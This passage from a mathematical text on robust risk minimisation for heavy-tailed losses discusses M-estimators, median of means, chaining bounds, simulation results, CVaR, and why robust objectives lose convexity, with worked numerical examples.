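The three-part split of ERM's excess risk in the first section also works here, with M-locations in place of averages. So the excess risk R(h̃) − R(h*), where h* is again the model with the smallest risk, is at most twice the largest error |θ̂(h) − R(h)| over models h in the class. The same argument works for any risk estimate that is accurate for all models at once.

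For a list of N models, Catoni's bound gives such an estimate almost immediately. Suppose the variance of every model's loss is at most v, and allow each M-location a failure probability N times smaller than before. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(N/δ), both in the formula for b and in the error bound. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model's error is then at most

√(2v·log(N/δ)/(n − 2·log(N/δ))).

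For 1000 models, n = 1000, v = 1 and a total failure probability of 5 percent, the bound is 0.147, compared with 4.5 from Chebyshev's inequality and 0.146 from the Gaussian formula. When choosing 10 variables out of 100, the bound is 0.27, compared with about 580,000 from Chebyshev's inequality. The robust bound grows very little as the number of models N increases, because it depends on N only through log N.

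In the example from the first section, a single loss of 1000 in the sample made ERM choose model B, whose loss is always 1.5, over model A. The robust rule correctly chooses A. With b = 8.57, which suits a variance of 1, A's M-location in that sample is 1.08, below B's 1.5.

The assumption about v is restrictive because v must bound the variance of every model in the class, including the bad ones, and the user has to know such a bound. One erratic model can therefore weaken the protection for all the others. Adding model C from the same example, whose variance is about 499, raises v to 499 and b to about 191. In the same unlucky sample, A's M-location is now 1.57, which puts A behind B again. With a short list of models, one could give each its own scale if its variance were known, but Brownlees and colleagues use a single bound throughout.

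### Infinitely many models

A linear regression has infinitely many possible coefficient vectors, so log(N/δ) is infinite and the bound above gives no guarantee. The bound is also looser than necessary because it treats the errors of different models as unrelated. Two regressions whose coefficients differ by 0.001 have almost the same loss on every data point, so their estimates have almost the same error.

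Chaining uses the fact that the error changes little between nearby models. It covers the class with a series of increasingly fine grids, starting with one of only a few models. Steps between nearby models on successive grids then lead from the coarsest grid to any model in the class. The finer grids have many more steps to control, but the steps are shorter, so the error changes less over each one. If the steps shrink fast enough to make up for their growing number, the total error stays finite. The resulting measure of the class's size depends on how many models are needed to cover it at each resolution.

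The sample mean suits this argument because the difference between two models' averages is itself an average of independent terms. The difference between two M-locations is not. Brownlees and colleagues get round the problem by holding the location fixed at

θ₀ = R(h*) + v/b + 2b·log(1/δ)/n,

a little above the smallest risk. For a fixed θ₀, the average pull r_h(θ₀) of a model's losses, in units of loss, is an ordinary average. The slope of ψ never exceeds 1, so switching from one model to another changes each pull by no more than it changes the loss, and chaining applies.

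With high probability θ̂(h*) is at most θ₀. Since θ̂(h̃) is no larger than θ̂(h*), the average pull of the losses of h̃ at θ₀ is then zero or negative. A chaining argument shows that the expected pull is at most some small ε. The expected pull is roughly R(h̃) − θ₀, with a bias of order v/b, so the risk of h̃ is at most θ₀ + v/b + 2ε.

Both of their theorems assume independent data points from one distribution, non-negative losses, a known v that bounds the variance of every model's loss, and δ below 1/3. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ, on condition that the bound itself is no larger than b, which is true once n is large enough. Their first theorem states that

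R(h̃) − R(h*) ≤ 6[v/b + 2b·log(1/δ)/n] + K·log(2/δ)·[γ₂(d)/√n + γ₁(D)/n].

Here K is a universal constant, and γ₂(d) and γ₁(D) are chaining measures of the size of the class. The distance d between two models is the root mean square difference between their losses. The distance D is the largest difference between their losses on any possible data point, so the class must be bounded in D. With b = √(nv/(2·log(1/δ))), the part that contains b equals 12√(2v·log(1/δ)/n).

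The second theorem drops D. Let Γ be a level that the chaining size of the class exceeds with probability at most δ/8, when one measures distances between models on the sample itself. The part of the bound that depends on the size of the class then becomes

K·max(Γ, diameter of the class under d)·√(log(8/δ)/n).

These theorems are useful only for showing how the excess risk shrinks with n, because their constants are so large. For n = 1000, v = 1 and δ = 0.001, the part containing b alone comes to 1.41, compared with an error of 0.118 for a single model. The proof allows the constant in the chaining step to be as large as 384·log 2, or about 266.

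### Rates for regression and clustering

For absolute loss, |g(z) − y|, the first theorem applies directly. On any data point, the losses of two models differ by at most the difference between their predictions, however extreme y is. Brownlees and colleagues assume bounded predictions, a model class that is not too rich, and a known upper bound on E[Y²]. The excess risk is then of order 1/√n, the rate that classical theory gives for bounded Y.

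Squared loss is harder because the gap between two models' losses grows with |y|, which makes D infinite. The second theorem still gives a rate of 1/√n, but the variance of a squared loss involves the fourth power of Y, so the user needs to know a bound on E[Y⁴]. The theorem's bound also contains a term in 1/(nδ), because the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to the sample average of Y², so for very small δ the method has some of the same weakness as the sample mean.

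In k-means clustering, the model is a set of k centres and the loss is the distance from a data point to the nearest centre. A finite second moment is enough to bound the excess risk of robust training. With m-dimensional data and a bound V on the variance, the excess risk is of order √(Vk/n) + √(mk/n), times a factor of log(1/δ). This result also requires a known limit on how far the centres can lie from the origin. An earlier bound by Telgarsky and Dasgupta, for data with p finite moments, was of order n^(−1/2+2/p), which shrinks only as n^(−1/4) when p = 8.

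### Simulations

Brownlees and colleagues tested the rule on data with Pareto noise. In the regression experiment, the response was a linear function of five Gaussian inputs, each pair with correlation 0.9, plus a recentred Pareto error. They compared ordinary least squares with minimising the M-location of the squared errors. In the clustering experiment, the data came from four groups in the plane, again with Pareto noise, and they compared the usual k-means algorithm with an M-estimation variant. They varied the tail exponent from 2.01 to 6.01 and n from 50 to 1000, and ran each combination 1000 times.

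The table gives the percentage by which the excess risk of ordinary training exceeded that of the robust rule.

| Tail exponent | Regression, n = 50 | Regression, n = 500 | Regression, n = 1000 | k-means, n = 50 | k-means, n = 500 | k-means, n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 3872.1 | 222.7 | 142.8 | 823.8 | 6278.9 | 10,684.6 |
| 2.50 | 169.2 | 106.7 | 57.4 | 404.5 | 4255.4 | 9093.6 |
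| 3.01 | 137.6 | 52.5 | 63.5 | 301.1 | 298.6 | 1560.2 |
| 4.01 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 73.8 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| 5.01 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| 6.01 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The improvements are percentages of the robust rule's excess risk, so they look larger than a reader might expect. An improvement of 222.7 percent means that least squares had 3.2 times the excess risk of the robust rule, or equivalently that the robust rule removed 69 percent of the excess risk of least squares. The robust rule never did worse than ordinary training, and at an exponent of 6.01 the two performed nearly the same.

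The largest gains occur in settings the theory does not cover. The theorem for squared loss needs a finite fourth moment, so it covers only tail exponents above 4. Among the rows it covers, the largest regression gain at n = 500 is 15.7 percent. The clustering experiment is also outside the theory, because it measured squared distances and the theorem for k-means is about plain distances. At an exponent of 2.01, the squared error has an exponent of about 1.005, so its variance is infinite and no finite v exists. The results there are encouraging, but they do not confirm the theorem.

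In regression, the gains are also small relative to the total risk. For least squares with five Gaussian inputs and independent errors, the expected excess risk equals the error variance times 5/(n − 6). At n = 500 that is about 1 percent of the smallest possible risk, so even a perfect method would lower the average total risk by only about 1 percent. At n = 50 the excess would be about 11 percent. The reported results are averages over the 1000 runs, although the theory predicts the biggest advantage in the worst runs. The experiments also compared the method only with ordinary training, so they don't show whether a remedy that needs less computation, such as regression with Huber's penalty, would have done as well.

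### Losses with infinite variance

Fang and colleagues extend the theory to losses with a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2. They assume that E[|L(h)|^p] is at most v for every model, again with v known, and use the generalised influence functions from the previous section. For a list of N models and the best b, the excess risk is at most a constant times

v^(1/p)·(log(2N/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

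With p = 1.5, v = 1, N = n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 1.3.

For infinite classes, the inequality behind the first theorem of Brownlees and colleagues no longer suffices, because it uses the expected square of the difference between two models' losses, which may now be infinite. Fang and colleagues restrict themselves to influence functions whose values at any two points x₁ and x₂ differ by at most a constant times |x₁ − x₂|^(p/2). The squared difference is then at most a constant times |x₁ − x₂|^p, whose expectation is finite, so a modified version of chaining works. The excess risk shrinks at the rate n^(−(p−1)/p), which is the best possible rate for estimating even a single mean.

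For squared loss, a finite p-th moment of the loss requires only a finite moment of order 2p of the errors, so this theory covers errors with tail exponents between 2 and 4, where the simulations of Brownlees and colleagues found their largest gains. However, its worst-case guarantees there are weak. The guaranteed rate is about n^(−1/3) for an exponent of 3.01, n^(−1/5) for 2.5, and about n^(−0.005) for 2.01, which is practically no improvement as n grows. In the simulations, where the errors were independent of Gaussian inputs, even least squares had an expected excess risk roughly proportional to 1/n.

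### Averaging within blocks first

Median of means divides the sample into blocks, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of the averages. A training objective follows by choosing the model for which this median is smallest. Mathieu and Minsker (2021), in *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, study a family of objectives that runs from this one to the rule of Brownlees and colleagues. They split the n losses into k blocks of m = n/k each, compute the block averages A_1(h), …, A_k(h), and take the value of θ that minimises

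ρ(√m·(A_1(h) − θ)/Δ) + … + ρ(√m·(A_k(h) − θ)/Δ),

where ρ is a smooth version of Huber's penalty and Δ is a scale. The penalty ρ(x) = |x| would give median of means. With blocks of one data point and Δ of order σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses, the estimate behaves like Catoni's.

Catoni's estimator avoids bias by discounting very few losses. Averaging the losses in large blocks first allows more aggressive discounting, because the central limit theorem makes the distribution of the block averages nearly symmetric, so the effects of discounting on the two sides almost cancel. For losses from an exponential distribution with mean 1, Huber's estimator with b = 1.345 settled 0.107 below the mean. With blocks of 100 and a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations of the block averages, it settles about 0.002 below.

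Blocks also help against contamination. If an adversary who has seen the data adds O outliers, these can spoil at most O blocks, so the estimate remains reliable if there are enough other blocks. In Mathieu and Minsker's bound, the term due to outliers is, up to constants, σ·O/√n when each block contains one point and Δ has Catoni's size, and at most σ√(O/n) when the blocks are large and k exceeds O by a sufficient factor. With 10,000 data points and 100 outliers, these are σ and 0.1σ. A smaller Δ achieves the second figure without blocks, as capping b does for a single mean, but both methods require knowing a limit on the number of outliers. Their bounds also don't assume that the losses of different models differ by a bounded amount.

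The bounds so far shrink no faster than 1/√n. ERM on well-behaved data can do much better, often reaching a rate of 1/n, when the following condition holds for some constant D and all models h close enough to optimal:

Var(L(h) − L(h*)) ≤ D²·(R(h) − R(h*)).

A model that is almost as good as h* must then have almost the same losses as h*. The sample gives an accurate comparison of such models because the sampling errors in their estimated risks nearly cancel. The condition holds, for example, for logistic regression with bounded predictions.

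Mathieu and Minsker prove that robust objectives can also have fast rates under this condition. A finite variance gives rates up to n^(−2/3), and a finite fourth moment of the loss gives rates up to n^(−3/4). At n = 10,000, these are about 0.002 and 0.001, considerably better than 1/√n (0.01) but still short of 1/n (0.0001). Their result for linear regression with squared loss also assumes bounded inputs and noise with a finite eighth moment. Such noise is only mildly heavy-tailed, far from the tail exponents of 2 to 3 at which the simulations showed large gains.

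### Estimating differences between losses

Robust estimates do not reach the 1/n rate because they are not linear. The difference between two models' average losses is the average of their loss differences, so whatever the losses have in common cancels. The difference between two M-locations lacks this property. *Asymptotic normality of robust risk minimizers* (Minsker, 2020) identifies this as the difficulty that a second group of methods avoids by estimating R(h) − R(h′) directly from the differences L_i(h) − L_i(h′).

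Suppose one model predicts 0 and another 0.1, and the correct answer is 1000. Their squared losses are 1,000,000 and about 999,800. An M-estimator would heavily discount both as extreme values, but they differ by only about 200. The differences between the two models' losses have a much smaller variance than the losses themselves, so b can be smaller and the estimate more accurate. With absolute loss and bounded predictions, the differences are bounded even if the variance of the loss is infinite.

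The best model h* minimises the largest value of R(h) − R(h′) over all models h′, since that value is 0 for h* and positive for any model with a larger risk. Min-max methods compare models in pairs by replacing R(h) − R(h′) with a robust estimate computed from the differences between the two models' losses, then solve the resulting problem. In the median-of-means tournaments of Lugosi and Mendelson, roughly, a model beats another if its average loss is lower in more than half of the blocks, and the method selects a model that wins its matches.

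Minsker compares direct minimisation of the robust risk with a min-max version, for models with a fixed number of parameters and a Huber-type estimate computed on blocks of data. Both methods converge to the right parameters as the sample grows. In large samples, the variance of the min-max estimates is often as small as with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), while direct minimisation often gives a larger variance. Minsker's consistency proof for direct minimisation also requires the losses to have finite variance, but the min-max proof does not.

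Mathieu and Minsker add a second training step, based on differences in loss, to reach an excess risk of order 1/n. They split the data in half and train a first model on one half with the block-based objective. They then discard every model whose estimated risk is clearly worse than the first model's. They use the other half of the data to choose the remaining model with the smallest robust estimate of its loss minus the first model's loss. In linear and logistic regression with d parameters, the excess risk is of order d/n + s/n + O/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−s), for a range of s that widens as n grows. However, to decide which models to discard, the user must know an upper bound on the first model's excess risk.

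Min-max objectives are hard to compute, since every candidate has to face its worst rival. According to Mathieu and Minsker, the tournament methods are computationally intractable, and the practical algorithms for the min-max objective lack strong guarantees. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, met the same difficulty in a problem where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward y. They write the difference between the squared losses of two predictions f and f′ as

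(f − f′)² + 2(f − f′)(f′ − y).

Only the second part contains the noise, so the method applies Catoni's estimator to that part and leaves the rest as an ordinary sum. When the variance of the rewards is known, the learner's total shortfall grows with that variance and only logarithmically with the range of the rewards. Because the min-max problem can be hard to solve, another version builds a set of acceptable models and picks one at random.

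### Where ordinary training does nearly as well

Brownlees and colleagues remark that no bound like theirs can hold for ERM under heavy tails. They are right about the dependence on δ, but the bound of twice the largest error makes ERM look worse than it is. The excess risk is at most the amount by which the empirical risk underestimates the chosen model's risk plus the amount by which it overestimates the risk of h*. The chosen model could be any model in the class, so underestimates have to be small for all of them, while overestimates matter only for h*.

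Non-negative losses rarely produce large underestimates. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for all x ≥ 0, so the exponential-moment argument of the previous section works for the lower tail of a plain average, without any influence function. If E[L²] is at most q, the average falls short of the risk by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2q)). Chebyshev's inequality is needed only for h*, whose loss has standard deviation σ*. For ERM on a list of N models, the excess risk is then at most

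√(2q·log(N/δ)/n) + σ*/√(nδ)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Take N = n = 1000, σ* = 1 and q = 2. At a total failure probability of 5 percent, the bound is 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the robust rule with v = 1. At 0.2 percent, ERM's bound is 1.24 and the robust rule's is 0.34. The number of models hardly hurts ERM, and the case for a robust objective rests on rare samples in which the best model looks bad, like the one in which ERM rejected model A.

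Mendelson (2017), in *Learning without concentration for general loss functions*, develops a much more general argument of this one-sided kind for convex classes of models. ERM can only choose a model whose average loss on the sample is no larger than that of h*. To show that ERM does well, it is therefore enough to show that every model far from h* has a larger average loss than h*. The two averages do not have to be close to the true risks. For squared loss, the difference between the losses of h and h* on a data point is

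(h − h*)² + 2(h − h*)(h* − y),

where h and h* stand for the two predictions.

The squared part is never negative, so extreme values can only raise its average. Mendelson's small-ball method requires only that h and h* differ noticeably on a reasonable fraction of the data. For example, if (h − h*)² is at least a quarter of its expected value on half of all data points, its sample average will be at least about an eighth of the expected value, whatever the tails. Neither the predictions nor the correct answers have to be bounded, and a finite variance for y is usually enough.

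The part that contains the noise, h* − y, can have either sign, and heavy tails can still cause trouble there. Mendelson notes that squared loss grows so quickly that heavy-tailed data inevitably produce misleading sample points. The proposed remedy is to keep ERM but use a loss that grows linearly for large errors, such as Huber's, with the threshold matched to the noise level. ERM then has nearly Gaussian guarantees even if y is heavy-tailed. However, h* becomes the best model under the new loss, which can differ from the best model under squared loss when the noise is skewed. This remedy suits regression, where the loss is a modelling choice, but it is less suitable when the loss is a real cost, like an insurance claim, and the user cares about its expected value.

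### Should both kinds of error count equally?

Deviation bounds treat an estimate that is 0.1 too high and one that is 0.1 too low as equally bad. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2026) argue that this is the wrong criterion when the estimate guides a decision. Underestimating a decision's expected loss means the decision will perform worse than predicted, while overestimating it only makes the decision look worse than it is. They therefore look for the least conservative estimator that keeps the probability of underestimation within a set limit.

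They work with revenue, which is the cost with its sign reversed, and assume that it is non-negative and possibly heavy-tailed. Their estimator considers every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sample, a measure of how hard it is to tell two distributions apart, is at most λ/n, and reports the smallest mean revenue among them. For λ > 1, the probability of overestimating the revenue is at most

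(e·λ·log n + e²)·e^(−λ),

or 0.9 percent for n = 1000 and λ = 10. Unlike the M-estimators, this method needs no variance or other moment as an input. They prove that, as n grows, any estimator with the same guarantee is at least as conservative as theirs with a slightly smaller λ.

The objection is fairly strong against training on an M-location, because the M-location falls furthest below the risk for the models with the heaviest upper tails. This is why model C looked better than a model with a constant loss of 1 when b was too small. The plain average can also make a heavy-tailed model look better than it is, but this error goes away as the amount of data grows, whereas with the M-location b must grow too.

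The estimator of Van Parys and Zwart does not solve this problem, because it assumes non-negative revenue, which means that costs have an upper limit and the extreme values are large gains. If losses have no upper limit, a distribution very close to the sample can put a tiny probability on an arbitrarily large loss, so the worst-case mean is infinite. Van Parys and Zwart note that handling extremes in both directions would require at least an assumption such as a finite moment of some order above 1. Catoni's estimator needs the same kind of prior knowledge.

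## Why the training problem has two levels and is not convex

The guarantees for h̃, the model with the smallest M-location, take for granted that somebody can find it. Finding it means solving the problem

minimise θ̂(h) over h, where θ̂(h) is the θ that minimises ρ((L_1(h) − θ)/b) + … + ρ((L_n(h) − θ)/b).

This is a bi-level problem, meaning that its objective depends on the solution of another optimisation problem. The inner problem is to find the location of the losses of a given model h, and the outer problem is to find the model for which this location is smallest. Any change to h changes all n losses, which means solving the inner problem again.

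ERM has the same two-level structure, since the average loss R_n(h) is the M-location for a squared penalty. It usually isn't treated as a bi-level problem because the inner problem has an explicit solution, the average, which can be substituted into the outer problem. Huber's and Catoni's penalties have no such formula. Their M-location is defined only by the condition that the penalty's derivatives, evaluated at each loss's deviation from the M-location, sum to zero.

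The mean is also a sum with one term per data point, so the average loss on a random minibatch has expected value R_n(h). SGD depends on this property, and M-locations lack it. For example, the nine losses of 1 and one loss of 101 from earlier have an M-location of 1.56 under Huber's ψ with b = 5. A random minibatch of five has an M-location of 2.25 if it includes the large loss and 1 if it does not, which averages to 1.63. In minibatches of one, the M-location is the loss itself, so the average is 11, the ordinary mean.

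The inner problem is easy on its own, and the difficulty comes from the link between the two levels. The inner problem has one unknown no matter how many parameters the model has, which Minsker counts as an advantage over methods that must robustly estimate a whole gradient vector. Thirty steps of bisection narrow the search interval by a factor of about a billion, and each step only evaluates ψ at n numbers. For a large network, computing the n losses takes far more work than that.

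### Minimising over both levels at once

Minimising the inner sum over h and θ together would turn the two levels into one, but it solves a different problem.

Suppose model A has losses of 100, 100 and 100, and model B has losses of 1, 2 and 3. At θ = 100, every term of A's inner sum is zero, so the sum is zero, its smallest possible value. B's inner sum is smallest at θ = 2, where it equals ρ(1/b) + ρ(0) + ρ(−1/b), or 0.04 for Huber's penalty with b = 5. Joint minimisation therefore selects A, although each of A's losses is more than thirty times as large as any of B's.

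The inner sum measures how far the losses lie from a common value, but not how large that value is. With a squared penalty, joint minimisation selects the model whose losses have the smallest sample variance. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 percent has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or about 2.30, on every example. Its inner sum is zero, so no classifier can do better under joint minimisation, even though this one ignores its input.

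For a given h, the robust objective is the θ that minimises the inner sum, so training seeks the h whose minimising θ is smallest. Minimising the sum jointly over h and θ instead finds the pair with the smallest sum, and the h in that pair need not have the smallest minimising θ. Joint minimisation would be correct if the outer objective were the minimum value of the sum, because minimising over θ and then over h gives the same value as minimising over all pairs.

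### Conditional value-at-risk

Finance has a well-known problem in which the shortcut is exact. The value-at-risk (VaR) of a portfolio at the 90 percent level is the smallest amount that its loss stays within with probability 90 percent. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the losses beyond that amount, which is the average of the worst tenth. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, work with the function

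F(h, θ) = θ + (1/w)·E[max(L(h) − θ, 0)],

where w is the fraction of worst losses, 0.1 in this case. They assume for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps, and prove that the minimum value of F over θ is the CVaR of h. The θ at which F reaches its minimum is the VaR, or, if a whole interval of values does so, the left end of that interval.

CVaR is the minimum of F over h, so minimising F over h and θ together finds the model with the smallest CVaR. If the losses are convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex, the joint problem is convex. For a portfolio, whose loss is linear in the holdings, replacing the expectation with an average over sampled scenarios gives a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

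With w = 1/3, F for model B is θ + max(1 − θ, 0) + max(2 − θ, 0) + max(3 − θ, 0), which has a minimum of 3, B's worst loss. For model A the minimum is 100, so joint minimisation selects B. This happens because the first term of F, θ, penalises a high location, and the inner sum of an M-estimator has no such term.

Jointly minimising F does not solve the problem of minimising VaR, its argmin. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that this problem "is not covered directly" by their method. They suggest minimising CVaR instead, partly because CVaR is never below VaR, so a portfolio with a low CVaR must also have a low VaR. They also prove that the two problems have the same solution when the losses are normally distributed, the level is at least 50 percent and the minimum expected return constraint is binding for both. This result does not apply to heavy-tailed losses, which are not normal.

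CVaR cannot replace an M-location as a robust objective, since it averages the very losses that an M-estimator discounts. But it does show how little an argmin determines about the joint problem. VaR is itself an M-location. It minimises a tilted version of the absolute value, a penalty that charges 1 − w per unit for losses above θ and w per unit for losses below it. A short calculation shows that

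F(h, θ) = (average loss of h) + (1/w)·(average tilted penalty).

The average loss does not depend on θ, so adding it to the penalty leaves the minimising θ unchanged for every model. But it does change which models joint minimisation selects, from those with the most equal losses to those with the smallest CVaR.

Similarly, adding any function of h to the inner sum of an M-estimator leaves θ̂(h) unchanged. If that function were θ̂(h) minus the minimum of the inner sum, joint minimisation would return the model with the smallest M-location. But computing this function requires solving the inner problem first. Objectives that merge the two levels, covered in a later section, add something easier to compute, so they minimise something other than θ̂(h).

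### One level with a constraint

There is an exact way to write the problem on one level, provided that ψ never decreases:

minimise θ over h and θ, subject to ψ((L_1(h) − θ)/b) + … + ψ((L_n(h) − θ)/b) ≤ 0.

For a fixed model h, the sum is positive when θ is far below all the losses, never increases as θ rises, and first reaches zero at θ̂(h). (If the sum is zero on a whole interval, we take θ̂(h) to be its lower end.) The constraint therefore fails for every θ below θ̂(h) and holds for every θ from there upwards, so the smallest feasible θ over all models is the smallest M-location. For models A and B, the constraint holds from θ = 100 and θ = 2 respectively, so the solution is B.

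The condition on ψ is essential. Some robust estimators use a ψ that returns to zero for very distant points, so that the worst values have no influence. If θ were far enough below every loss, ψ would be zero at all of them and the constraint would hold, so θ could decrease without limit. The constrained form is also less convenient when b comes from the data. In Sun's method, b depends on h through its own minimisation, so the constraint contains a nested problem.

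With b fixed, the constrained form suggests a search procedure. Choose a target θ₀ and ask whether any model has an M-location of θ₀ or less. To answer, minimise

ψ((L_1(h) − θ₀)/b) + … + ψ((L_n(h) − θ₀)/b)

over h. If the minimum is zero or negative, such a model exists and one can try a lower target. Otherwise the target has to go up. Each of these problems has the form of ordinary training, with one term per data point, so minibatches work again. Brownlees and colleagues use the same idea in their proof when they hold the location fixed at θ₀ in order to apply chaining.

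This procedure needs the true minimum over h for each target. A solver that stops at a poor local minimum may find a positive sum when a better model would make it negative, and the search then wrongly treats θ₀ as unreachable. How often this happens depends largely on whether the problem is convex.

### An example with two separate minima

A continuous function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes cannot converge to a poor one. In linear regression with squared error and in logistic regression, each loss L_i(h) is a convex function of the parameters, so the average R_n(h) is convex too. Minsker writes that favourable properties such as convexity "are usually lost" when a robust estimate replaces the average.

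Three data points are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the model has one parameter h between 0 and 1, and its losses on the three points are 10h, 0 and 10 − 10h. All three are linear in h and therefore convex. Their average is 10/3 for every h, so every h minimizes the ERM objective. The table gives the M-location under Huber's ψ with b = 1.

| h | Losses | Average loss | M-location |
|---|---|---|---|
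| 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 3.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 9 | 3.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5, 0, 7.5 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5, 0, 5 | 3.33 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5, 0, 2.5 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 0.5 |

At h = 0, the two losses of 0 each pull the estimate θ down with strength θ, and the loss of 10 pulls it up with the maximum strength of 1, so the pulls balance at θ = 0.5. At h = 1/2, the two losses of 5 each pull θ up with strength 5 − θ, and the loss of 0 pulls it down with strength 1, so the pulls balance at θ = 4.5. The objective is therefore not convex, because a convex function equal to 0.5 at both ends could not exceed 0.5 in the middle.

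The M-location is smallest when the whole loss falls on one data point, because ψ treats that loss as an extreme value and limits its influence. When two data points share the loss, they form the majority, and the loss of 0 becomes the extreme value. The size of the loss on a single sacrificed point hardly matters. If the first loss were 1000h instead of 10h, the M-location at h = 1 would still be 0.5, while the average loss would be 333. Giving up on that data point is sensible if its label is wrong, but misleading if the loss is real.

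The endpoints h = 0 and h = 1 are equally good in this example, so it makes no difference which one gradient descent reaches. We can break the tie by adding h to each of the three losses, which become 11h, h and 10 − 9h. The M-location also rises by h, so the objective is now 0.5 at h = 0 and 1.5 at h = 1. With small steps, gradient descent ends at h = 0 from any starting point below 0.55 and at h = 1 from any starting point above 0.55. At h = 1 the M-location is higher, and the average loss is 4.33 instead of 3.33. The average loss is 10/3 + h, so ERM reaches h = 0 from every starting point.

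### Why limiting extreme losses rules out convexity

Other robust location estimates are also non-convex in the losses, as the M-location with Huber's ψ is. With Huber's ψ and b = 1, the M-location of the losses 0, 0 and L is L/3 as L rises from 0 to 1.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger L. A convex function that has started to rise must keep rising at least as fast, so it cannot level off. Any location estimate that responds to a loss at first and then stops responding as the loss becomes extreme is therefore not convex in the losses. This applies to the median, median of means with at least three blocks, and the trimmed mean. The M-location with Catoni's widest ψ is also non-convex, because it keeps rising but ever more slowly.

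Which M-locations are convex, then? The answer comes from mathematical finance, where a risk measure is a rule that assigns to each financial position the capital it needs. The measure is convex if a mixture of two positions never needs more capital than the same mixture of their separate requirements, which is a way of saying that diversification does not add risk. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, developed a theory of convex risk measures with shortfall risk as a case study. *Submodular risk measures* (2026) gives the definition. The shortfall risk of a random loss X is the number m for which

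E[ℓ(X − m)] = ℓ(0),

where ℓ is strictly increasing and convex. If one sets ℓ(x) = ψ(x/b) and takes the expectation over the n losses in the sample, this becomes the equation for θ̂(h), except that ψ is not convex.

Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, drops the requirement that ℓ be convex and allows any ℓ that is nondecreasing and not constant. The risk is the smallest amount of capital that brings the expected value of ℓ down to a given threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the constrained form of the training problem for a single model. Weber's class includes the mean, for which ℓ(x) = x, VaR, for which ℓ is a step function, and M-locations with a bounded ψ. Weber proves that a risk measure in this class is convex if and only if ℓ is convex.

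One direction has a short proof. Let two models have losses L_i and L′_i on the same data, with M-locations θ and θ′, and let each data point's averaged loss be (L_i + L′_i)/2. If ψ is convex, the pull of each averaged loss on the midpoint (θ + θ′)/2 is at most the average of the pulls of L_i on θ and L′_i on θ′. Each model's pulls sum to zero, so the pulls of the averaged losses sum to at most zero. By the constrained form, the M-location of the averaged losses is then at most (θ + θ′)/2.

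For the other direction, Weber constructs a counterexample for every ℓ that is not convex. Such an ℓ has two points x and y with ℓ((x + y)/2) > (ℓ(x) + ℓ(y))/2. One position loses x in some scenarios and y in other, equally likely ones, and a second position does the reverse. In the remaining scenarios both lose the same amount, which Weber chooses so that both positions just meet the threshold. The average of the two positions loses (x + y)/2 wherever they lose x or y, so it fails to meet the threshold. The three-point example has the same pattern, since losses of 0 and 10 swap between the first and third data points while the second stays at 0.

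The theorem is about all distributions, so its conclusion need not hold for a very small sample. With two losses and a strictly increasing, odd ψ, the M-location is always the midpoint, which is the mean, so the difficulty starts with three losses.

A bounded ψ can't be convex, because a convex function that rises anywhere keeps rising at least as fast as a straight line. Convex choices can limit the influence of small losses, as ψ(x) = max(x, −1) does, but they can't limit the influence of large ones. Another convex choice is ℓ(x) = exp(ax) with a > 0 and a threshold of 1, which gives (1/a)·log of the average of exp(aL_i) and puts extra weight on extreme losses. If doubling every loss must also double the risk, Weber shows that ℓ must consist of two straight lines that meet at zero, with the slope above zero at least as steep as the slope below it. The resulting risk measures, called expectiles,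 include the mean, and the others put more weight on the upper tail.

Using a different inner objective does not get around this. A quantity is elicitable if it is the θ that minimises the average of some score S(θ, L_i), which need not have the form ρ((L_i − θ)/b). According to *Portfolio Optimization under Shortfall Risk Constraint* (2015), Weber first showed that, under regularity conditions, an elicitable risk measure is a shortfall risk for some ℓ, and later work showed that ℓ must be convex if the risk measure is. *Risk measures with the CxLS property* (2014) relaxes Weber's assumptions and finds the same class, extended to allow an ℓ that takes infinite values. It also confirms that expectiles are the only elicitable risk measures that are convex and scale in proportion to the losses.

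Training needs an objective that is convex in the parameters h, and convexity in the losses alone does not guarantee this. If every L_i(h) is convex, a quantity computed from the losses is guaranteed to be convex in h when it is convex in the losses and never decreases when a loss increases. The table shows which quantities have both properties.

| Quantity | Never falls when losses rise | Convex in the losses |
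|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes |
| Median, VaR | Yes | No |
| M-location with bounded, non-decreasing ψ | Yes | No |
| Minimum value of the inner sum (convex ρ) | No | Yes |

Models A and B illustrate the last row, since raising B's losses to 100 lowers the minimum of the inner sum to zero. A similar problem arises in *Learning with risks based on M-location* (Holland, 2020), which replaces the M-location with the minimum value of a location plus a measure of deviation. That risk is convex in the losses, but it can fall when losses rise, so it need not be convex in h even if every loss is convex in h.

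### What a larger scale changes

Increasing b makes the problem less severe. In the example with losses 10h, 0 and 10 − 10h, it shrinks the hump in the middle.

| b | M-location at h = 0 and h = 1 | M-location at h = 1/2 | Height of the hump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |

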